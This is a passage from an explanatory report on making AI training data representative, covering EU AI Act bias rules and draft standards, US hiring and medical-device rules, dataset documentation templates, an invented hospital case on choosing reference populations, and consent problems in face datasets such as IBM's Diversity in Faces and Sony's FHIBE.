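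The exception concerns "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* allows a provider to use such data to detect and correct bias only to the extent strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The provider must limit re-use, control access and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and keep a record of why it needed them.

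Two of these conditions can make good testing harder. Each new version of a system needs a new test, so a provider that deletes its ethnicity records after the first correction may have to collect them again. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent small hospitals, which may have only a handful of cases each, from pooling these records, and it could hinder an independent audit.

Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of systems that are not high-risk. An employer could use it to test a purchased CV-screening tool on its own applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that the amendment creates no obligation to detect bias. Providers of high-risk systems still have that obligation under Article 10. Deployers have a narrower obligation under Article 26 to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative.

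### When the rules take effect

No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Before the Act was amended, it required stand-alone systems to comply from 2 August 2026.

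Orrick adds that the rules will cover a stand-alone system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the starting date. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The draft standards for bias and datasets

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request, to translate the Act's general requirements into procedures. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to a standard, a system that conforms to that standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves.

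Two draft standards, prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18284 on datasets, support Article 10. The European Parliament's briefing reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in its public enquiry, when national members vote and comment, could also skip the final vote, and the committee would save the comments for the next version.

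The two drafts have advanced at different speeds. The bias draft opened for public comment in October 2026, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, lists an English version dated November on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The dataset draft was still under development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

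Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has completed the process so far. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the standard's enquiry produced 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. The Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October 2026, nearly a year after CEN and CENELEC announced the enquiry. At the same pace, the bias standard would be ready in autumn 2027, only a month or two before the first providers have to comply.

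The dataset standard will probably do the most to define "representative" in law. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, its scope includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. James Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for both drafts, listed the headings of the June 2025 versions in his slides (Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, 2025). Both treated raw data separately from annotations such as labels.

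The slides also show that much was still unsettled. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to the heading on measures of bias. The committee was not standardising the exception for sensitive data, partly because it did not know how to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into a technical procedure.

By October 2026 the bias draft had become more definite. Napolitano reports that it requires providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the provider must choose and justify a measure of bias and set error tolerances before testing. The provider records all this in the technical documentation as a "bias profile", which is different from the three-number Data Bias Profile of Ceccon and colleagues. Providers must test the data and the system's outputs, but the draft only recommends testing its real-world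 effects.

Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents a provider from relaxing it after a bad result. But one tolerance will not suit groups of every size. Ferrara criticises fixed thresholds such as the American four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Suppose a tool's long-run selection rate is 30 per cent for every group, which puts the warning line at 24 per cent. If the test includes only 20 people from a small group, that group's measured rate will fall below the line by chance about one time in four.

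The same rule can miss a real difference between large groups. With 10,000 people in each of two groups, selection rates of 30 and 25 per cent would pass, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and show when there are too few people to reach a conclusion.

### Who chooses the measure of fairness?

Napolitano's main objection is that the provider still chooses the measure. For the invented model that interviewed 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, a provider would report a gap of 30 percentage points if it compared selection rates or true positive rates, but no gap if it measured how reliable an interview decision is.

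The draft's scope may widen this freedom. DIN says the draft covers bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their specification of the system, in the context of the AI Act. A school that specified a program to reproduce its selection panel's gradings, as St George's in effect did, might argue that the panel's habits were part of the specification. The reference to the Act should limit such arguments, since a provider cannot make prohibited discrimination lawful by writing it into a specification.

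When suitability or illness is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all the usual fairness measures at once, and the right one depends on the use. Equal selection rates may be a defensible aim for job interviews, but they would be harmful in diagnosing a disease that is more common in one group. Requiring developers to justify their choice of measure is therefore more reasonable than making a single measure compulsory, provided that somebody examines the justification.

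Often nobody outside the company checks what a developer says about its data. Napolitano notes that most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can assess their own compliance without an external audit, and that only they and the authorities see the bias profile. A rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or how much bias it considers acceptable. Few CV-screening tools attract the kind of outside investigation that preceded the French ruling on Facebook's job advertisements. In that case, Global Witness found that women made up 93 per cent of the people shown an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6 per cent of those shown one for mechanics.

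Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, see a deeper problem in asking standards bodies, which are mainly technical, to settle questions of value that lawmakers left open. These bodies could answer the questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek agreement among groups with opposing interests, which may be impossible. Davis and Schmidt warn that a standard could be too vague to be useful or too rigid for the variety of AI systems, though in July 2025 they thought there was still time to change course. Equinet's guide for national equality bodies, *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), lists ambiguous thresholds and the fit between fairness measures and the law among the open challenges.

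Outsiders also have difficulty finding out who is writing the standards. The EU's ombudsman received a complaint that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC publish who sits on their AI committee or which interests those members represent. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to improve transparency. The committee has surveyed its own diversity, and 146 of the 195 eligible people replied, but the ETUC newsletter cautions that the results may not be representative.

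### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 10, but the FDA has made similar recommendations for medical devices. In 2021, it joined the Canadian and British regulators in publishing principles that call for datasets representing the intended patient population. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers explain how their data compare with that population and report performance for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have reason to follow it when they need the FDA's permission to sell a device.

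Developers of hiring and credit systems must look mainly to discrimination law. Under disparate impact, which resembles indirect discrimination in Europe, an employer may have to justify a selection method that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order that told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order cannot repeal the disparate-impact rules that Congress wrote into employment law, so job applicants can still sue. But a developer whose data lead to unequal results now has less reason to expect a federal investigation.

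Some states and cities have moved in the opposite direction:

- Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.
- California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make testing for bias relevant to the defence against a discrimination claim and require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years.
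- New York City requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools, with results by sex and by race or ethnicity.

These rules concern the decisions a tool produces, so an employer can comply without comparing the training data with any reference population. A good result therefore depends on whether the people in the test resemble those who will apply.

### Four documentation templates

The AI Act's list of required technical documentation uses the word "datasheets" for descriptions of training data, including where the data came from, how the provider selected them and how people labelled them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had popularised the term with *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018. Their template lists questions for the makers of a dataset, including whether it is a sample from a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative of that set and how they verified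 this. If it is not representative, they should explain why, for example because they wanted more variety.

An honest answer can still mislead a later user, because the larger set may not be the target population. For example, if one group tends to avoid a hospital, the hospital could truthfully state that its records represent its patients, but someone could later use those records to decide which residents to invite for screening.

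Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson of Google introduced Data Cards in 2022 to help readers judge whether a dataset suits their purpose. A Data Card describes the dataset's sampling methods, its suitable and unsuitable uses, and the distribution of sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. It also records whether the dataset's makers collected those attributes intentionally.

Croissant, which the AI industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a standard format for dataset descriptions that software can read. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for collection methods, missing data, known biases and limitations. Software can check whether the field for biases has been filled in, but not whether the entry is true.

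The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024, are specific to health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations, which address the makers and users of datasets. Makers should report which groups are missing and why, and how they defined and recorded attributes. Users should identify groups at risk of harm in the setting where they plan to use the system, and evaluate how well the system works for those groups.

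| Template | What it asks about representativeness | Reference population |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Is the sample representative of a larger set, and how did the makers check? | Whatever larger set the makers name |
| Data Cards | How did the makers sample, and how are sensitive attributes distributed? | Left to the reader to infer from the stated uses |
| Croissant with its extension | What biases, limitations and missing data do the makers know of? | None required |
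| STANDING Together | Who is included, who is missing, and who may be at risk? | People in the setting of use |

For a high-stakes system, STANDING Together comes closest to what Article 10 requires, because it relates the data to a particular setting. A lender or employer could adapt most of it by replacing patients with applicants. A firm that builds on a general-purpose model can complete such a document only for its own data, because it rarely knows enough about the model's training data.

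### How completely do developers fill them in?

The quality of documentation varies widely. In a 2024 study, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent had text in every section that the site's community suggests, compared with 7.9 per cent of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, where makers would discuss biases and limitations, had the smallest share of the text.

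Public documents on medical devices often give just as little detail. In a 2025 study, Daniel Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 AI devices cleared by the FDA and found that the public summaries reported a clinical performance study for only 56 per cent. Of those studies, 29 per cent gave results by sex and 23 per cent addressed age groups. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) gave the summaries of 1,012 devices an average score of 3.3 on a 17-point scale. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than the summaries contain, but a hospital choosing a device usually has only the public version.

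A legal duty to publish does not guarantee better results. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the bias audits that New York City's law requires, and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had failed to comply, because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible agency had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

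## How can a team choose a reference population, and who should have a say?

Article 10 and the documentation templates leave the choice of a reference population largely to the developer. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard offer a framework of questions about purpose, sampling and evaluation. Developers should state the system's purpose and target population. They should say which concept of representativeness the sample is based on and describe their sampling in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. They should then judge whether the data represent the target population or are at least "good enough" for the aim. The example of an invented hospital shows how a team might answer these questions.

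### Purpose: the decision and the people it affects

Suppose a regional hospital discharges 12,000 adults a year, and its nurses have time to follow up 1,200 of them at home in the month after they leave. The nurses currently choose these patients, but the hospital wants a tool that ranks patients by their need for follow-up. Its patients come from the town, from villages more than an hour away, and from farms that employ seasonal workers.

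The tool affects more people than it ranks. If a patient gets a low score and no visit, relatives may have to provide the care, and a family doctor may have to deal with a problem that a nurse would have caught. Some ill people never reach the hospital because they cannot afford the journey or fear that someone will check their papers. The tool cannot rank them, but they lose out if the hospital spends money on follow-up instead of on a village clinic.

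The team chooses to rank only discharged patients, not everyone in the region who needs care, because the nurses cannot contact anyone else. The target population is therefore the people the hospital will discharge in the coming years. The team should write down this decision and the reason for it, because no later test will include the people it leaves out.

### Sampling: five candidate reference populations

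The table shows the make-up of five populations against which the team could judge its data.

| Candidate | Town | Villages | Farm workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the whole country | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Adults in the region | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Adults in the region with a serious long-term illness | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Patients discharged last year | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| Patients whom nurses followed up last year | 84% | 15% | 1% |

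The followed-up patients are the worst candidate for the reference population. Nurses visited about 12 per cent of the discharged patients from the town, 6 per cent of those from the villages and 3 per cent of the farm workers. If the team matched its data to this group, it would be treating the nurses' choices of whom to visit as correct, as St George's did with its panel's decisions.

The region's seriously ill adults could serve as a normative target, because discharged patients would probably resemble them if everyone could reach the hospital equally easily. Per seriously ill person, the villages have about half as many discharges as the town, and the farm workers have less than a third as many. But matching the data to this target would not bring more villagers to the hospital, which would take a clinic or a bus service.

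The team therefore uses discharged patients as the reference for its test data. For training, it aims for coverage, so it includes more villagers and farm workers than a proportional sample would. When it reports overall accuracy, it weights the test results to match the make-up of discharged patients.

### A separate reference for the labels

The easiest label for the hospital to use is readmission within a month, but this is a stand-in for need and counts only patients who come back. To check the label, nurses telephone a random sample from each group a month after discharge. They find that 20 per cent of patients in every group became ill enough to need more care, but the hospital's records show readmissions for only 16 per cent of patients from the town, 10 per cent of those from the villages and 5 per cent of farm workers.

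A model trained on readmissions would therefore rank a villager below an equally ill patient from the town, even if the dataset included the right share of villagers. The team needs a different reference for the labels, namely what the hospital would have recorded if it had checked on every patient the same way, which the telephone calls approximate.

If earlier visits prevented readmissions, the records also understate how much the visited patients needed those visits. Most of these patients lived in the town, so this error disadvantages the town and could partly hide the other error.

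The hospital also cannot tell from the calls what "need" should mean. A patient who is almost certain to get worse may gain little from a nurse's visit, while someone at moderate risk may need only help with a prescription. The hospital has to decide whether to rank patients by risk or by how much harm a nurse could prevent. Ranking by preventable harm requires evidence of how visits affect patients, which records of illness alone do not provide.

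### Evaluation: minimum numbers and limits

For each group, the team wants to estimate the share of patients in need that the tool finds, to within 10 percentage points. If that share is about 70 per cent, the team needs about 80 patients in need per group, and therefore about 400 completed calls. The hospital discharges 360 farm workers a year. If 60 per cent of them answer the telephone, the team needs nearly two years to reach 400, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

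In the meantime, the hospital could follow up every farm worker, but this would use 30 per cent of the places for 3 per cent of the patients. It could let nurses choose among the farm workers as before, but that practice has favoured patients from the town. Or it could use the tool for everyone and accept the uncertainty. The hospital can use statistics to estimate how large the uncertainty is, but it still has to decide who should bear it.

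Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend documenting a dataset's known limitations because other people may use it for purposes its makers never expected. The hospital should record that its data do not support conclusions about residents who never reach the hospital, and that nobody has tested the tool for choosing whom to screen. The hospital would also learn little from the data about women among the farm workers. If a third of the 400 were women, only about 27 of them would have needed more care, and the margin of error for them would be about 17 percentage points.

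Since no test can anticipate every later change, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also recommend monitoring a system in use. When the risks are high, they suggest starting in "shadow mode", in which the system makes predictions but nobody acts on them. The hospital could compare the tool's rankings with the nurses' choices for six months, then repeat the calls on a smaller scale each year.

The next table separates the parts of the choice that the team can investigate from those it has to decide and defend.

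| Step | What evidence can show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Who reaches the hospital and who does not | Whether to serve only those who do |
| Reference for the people | How the candidates differ | Whether to match present patients or those a fairer system would have |
| Reference for the labels | Whether a label misses more need in one group | What counts as need |
| Minimum numbers | The margin of error for each group | Which groups to test, and how much error to accept |
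| Limits | Where the tool has worked | When it is good enough to use |

### Who should decide?

Developers know the data best, but they have their own interests. A company that sells one tool to many hospitals will usually prefer a national reference because it can then avoid testing the tool separately for each buyer. Regulators can require developers to justify their choice and can reject a poor justification, but they are unlikely to know why patients in a particular village don't return to hospital.

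Chasalow and Levy note that advocates of participation make two different arguments: people may have a right to a voice in systems that affect their community, and they may have information that the designers lack. The hospital's patients may know that the last bus leaves before the clinic closes, or that farm workers lose a day's pay if they attend. That information could change the answer to a factual question, such as whether a missing readmission means that a patient recovered.

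A team that invites patients to help choose a reference population must also choose one for the patient panel. If the hospital fills 12 seats in proportion to its discharged patients, about nine people will come from the town, three from the villages and none from the farms. Giving each group four seats would give farm workers a third of the panel, although they are 3 per cent of patients. Chasalow and Levy point out that a call for "representative" participants can mean a call for varied views, proportional numbers or extra seats for marginalised people.

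People outside a group can also represent it. Chasalow and Levy give the example of legal advocates, who may protect the group's rights. A farm workers' lawyer might spot a risk to patients' privacy that the workers had not considered. But an advocate can misjudge what people want, so the hospital should not treat one as a substitute for the workers.

### What participants have changed

In the 1980s, American AIDS activists objected that drug trials admitted too narrow a range of patients. They argued for including women, people of colour, drug users and people already taking other medicines, as the sociologist Steven Epstein described in 1995. In effect, they were arguing that trials should reflect the people who would take the drugs. They also won voting seats on committees of the main government-funded trial network.

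In *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, Anna Lenhart writes that the epidemic also taught FDA officials the value of patients' knowledge. The FDA's Patient Representative Program now has a few hundred members, whom it trains and involves in decisions about drug trial design, the outcomes that trials measure, the balance of risks and benefits, and labelling. Lenhart writes that the FDA shared what it learned with drug companies, and that this improved how they involve patients. Better consultation is useful, but it does not by itself show that patients received better drugs.

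Participants have also helped design an algorithm directly. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a service that delivers donated food to charities. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a model of how they thought the service should allocate donations, and the researchers combined the models' rankings as votes. Lee and colleagues reported in 2019 that this made the process fairer and improved the distribution of the food. Because their models determined the ranking, the participants had a guaranteed influence on the outcome, unlike people who only comment at a meeting.

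### The June 2026 proposal and the problem of power

Lenhart's memo, dated 9 June 2026, proposes a similar program for "decision subjects", the people about whom an AI system helps to make decisions. It has recommendations for three parts of the US government:

- The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, would consult representatives about risks, tests before purchase and later monitoring.
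- NIST would involve them in drafting standards for particular uses, such as hiring.
- Congress would add similar programs to new AI laws, using a 2012 law on the FDA as a model.

For example, agencies could recruit job seekers through employment centres and libraries, and would train them not to be intimidated by experts. Lenhart also wants an evaluation of what the representatives changed. She argues that a few people can represent a whole community, and gives the example of FDA representatives, who often take part in patient groups and online forums and so bring in other people's experience as well as their own.

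Under the proposal, representatives could influence the choice of a reference population by advising on which measures and tests matter, but they would not control it. The model text for Congress requires an agency to "solicit the views" of decision subjects but not to follow them.

The main objection to consultation is that it can give a process legitimacy even when the people consulted have no real influence over it. Chasalow and Levy warn of this "participation-washing". Debate over who is on the panel can also distract from the question of whether anyone should use the technology at all. Lenhart acknowledges the danger and cites a 2023 assessment by Corbett and colleagues, which found that many participatory AI projects struggle to give people meaningful influence.

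The hospital could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which choices belong to the panel. Before anyone trains a model, it might let the panel choose the definition of need and the largest acceptable error for each group. On other choices, it could promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the panel's advice. The panel should also be able to recommend spending the money on a village clinic instead, so the hospital needs to consult it before managers sign a contract for the tool.

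### Faces collected for fairness

Being included in a dataset can also harm people. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of measurements from about a million photographs, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) explain that age, sex and skin colour were not enough to describe how faces vary, so they used ten sets of measurements, including distances between facial features, symmetry and contrast.

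They also considered what such a dataset should represent. Collecting every face in the world would be impractical and threaten privacy, so they wanted a sample with enough "coverage and balance". They concluded that they could not build one until someone had worked out what those words meant. The dataset was meant to help answer that question, but nobody had asked the people whose faces it included.

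The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing website. Many had Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a photographer's work. But *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) reports that neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had expressly agreed to this use. Photographers could ask IBM to remove a picture by emailing a link to it, but IBM did not publish the usernames of those whose pictures it had used. *Finders Keepers* (Robitzki) cites an NBC report that IBM deleted only four pictures for one photographer who had more than 1,000 in the collection. IBM replied that it took privacy seriously, gave access only to verified researchers and allowed people to opt out.

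In 2020 two plaintiffs sued IBM under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face measurements (Biometric Update's *One biometric data privacy case dismissed, two more pared back by judges*). Plaintiffs also sued Google for using the dataset. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports that Google settled on undisclosed terms, which leaves open whether the company broke the law.

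In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that workers for Randstad, a staffing firm, had offered people $5 gift cards to collect face scans for Google. The scans were for the face-unlock feature of the Pixel 4 phone, which Google said it wanted to work for all skin tones. Kahn (2019) writes in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* that the workers approached homeless people, students and people attending an awards show in Atlanta. The workers called the scan a "selfie game", and many participants later said they had not known what they were agreeing to. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019), workers also described pressing people to sign consent forms without reading them.

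Former workers said they had orders to look for homeless people, who were the least likely to talk to the media. Kahn attributes those orders to Google managers, but in The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People*, the source for the order in Atlanta says that no Google manager was present. Google suspended the project and in November admitted that the project had violated its policy (The Star's *Google admits ‘dark skin’ face scan project violated internal policy* (2019)).

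Google's aim was reasonable, because a phone that fails to recognise some of its buyers is a worse product for them. A better balance of skin tones would have corrected that fault however Google obtained the scans, so the usual measures of representativeness would not have shown how the workers treated the people they scanned.

### Are some groups better off outside the data?

Asking for consent would not satisfy every critic. Woody Hartzog, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, says that face recognition is harmful when inaccurate and becomes more oppressive as it gets more accurate. If police use it mainly to watch one group, that group may gain little from better accuracy, as the programmer Nabil Hassein argued in a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. Chasalow and Levy also mention a 2019 workshop titled "Please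 Don't Include Us".

One reply is that exclusion also does harm. Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019) notes that computer vision systems have misidentified dark-skinned Black people as criminals or failed to see them at all. People can also be harmed when there are no records of what others do to them. Chasalow and Levy cite the artist Mimi Onuoha, whose "Library of Missing Datasets" lists data that nobody has collected, such as statistics on police brutality. In such cases, a marginalised group may want more data about those in power but not about itself.

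Whether refusing to contribute data protects people depends largely on whether it would limit the system's use. For example, refusal could protect people if police would not buy face recognition that fails on a large part of the population, but it could leave the same people with more false matches if police would use it anyway. Refusal is also hard to do alone, because a model trained on some members of a group can make predictions about the others.

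The case for inclusion is stronger for the hospital, because it will rank farm workers whether or not their records are in the training data, and patients the tool correctly identifies get a nurse's visit. But some farm workers may fear that the hospital will pass their details to immigration officials. The team can leave immigration status out of the dataset, use distance and preferred language instead, and promise the same care to patients who refuse to share their data. Before promising to keep the data from other authorities, the team should also find out whether it legally can.

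### What consent costs: Sony's FHIBE

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, is an example of more careful data collection. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers asked for informed consent and required vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage. Median pay for the people in the images was 12 times the applicable minimum. Participants can withdraw their images at any time and keep the money, and the researchers have promised to replace withdrawn images where possible.

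The team bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on fixed costs such as quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each image it kept, not counting the working time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. A collection the size of IBM's would cost about $29 million at the same rate, even without the fixed costs. FHIBE is for testing models, and Xiang and colleagues say researchers still need to find ways to collect data ethically on the scale that training requires.

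About 45 per cent of FHIBE's images come from Africa and 4 per cent from Europe. This does not mirror the world's population, but it suits the dataset's purpose of finding errors in groups that other datasets neglect. But when the researchers divided the images into 1,234 groups by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, the median group had only nine images.

Well-intentioned measures also created new selection effects. Vendors paid more for hard-to-find participants, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit false images. The researchers removed 3,848 images because the sender might not have been the person shown. Participants also had to pass a short English test to show they could understand the instructions and forms. The test protected informed consent but excluded people who did not know English.

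Better tests can sometimes reduce the need to collect more pictures of faces. Three face-verification models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to greater variety in hairstyles. They suggest making the models more accurate across hairstyles instead of collecting more pictures from particular groups, which can add to the scrutiny marginalised people already face.

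Without ethically collected data, a developer who wants to check for bias may also decide not to check at all, which Xiang and colleagues list as one of the options. The hospital can collect its data more cheaply because it needs hundreds of telephone calls, not a million photographs. It should pay patients for their time, let them withdraw their answers later, and provide interpreters, since calls in the majority language alone would miss many of the farm workers whose needs the records already understate.
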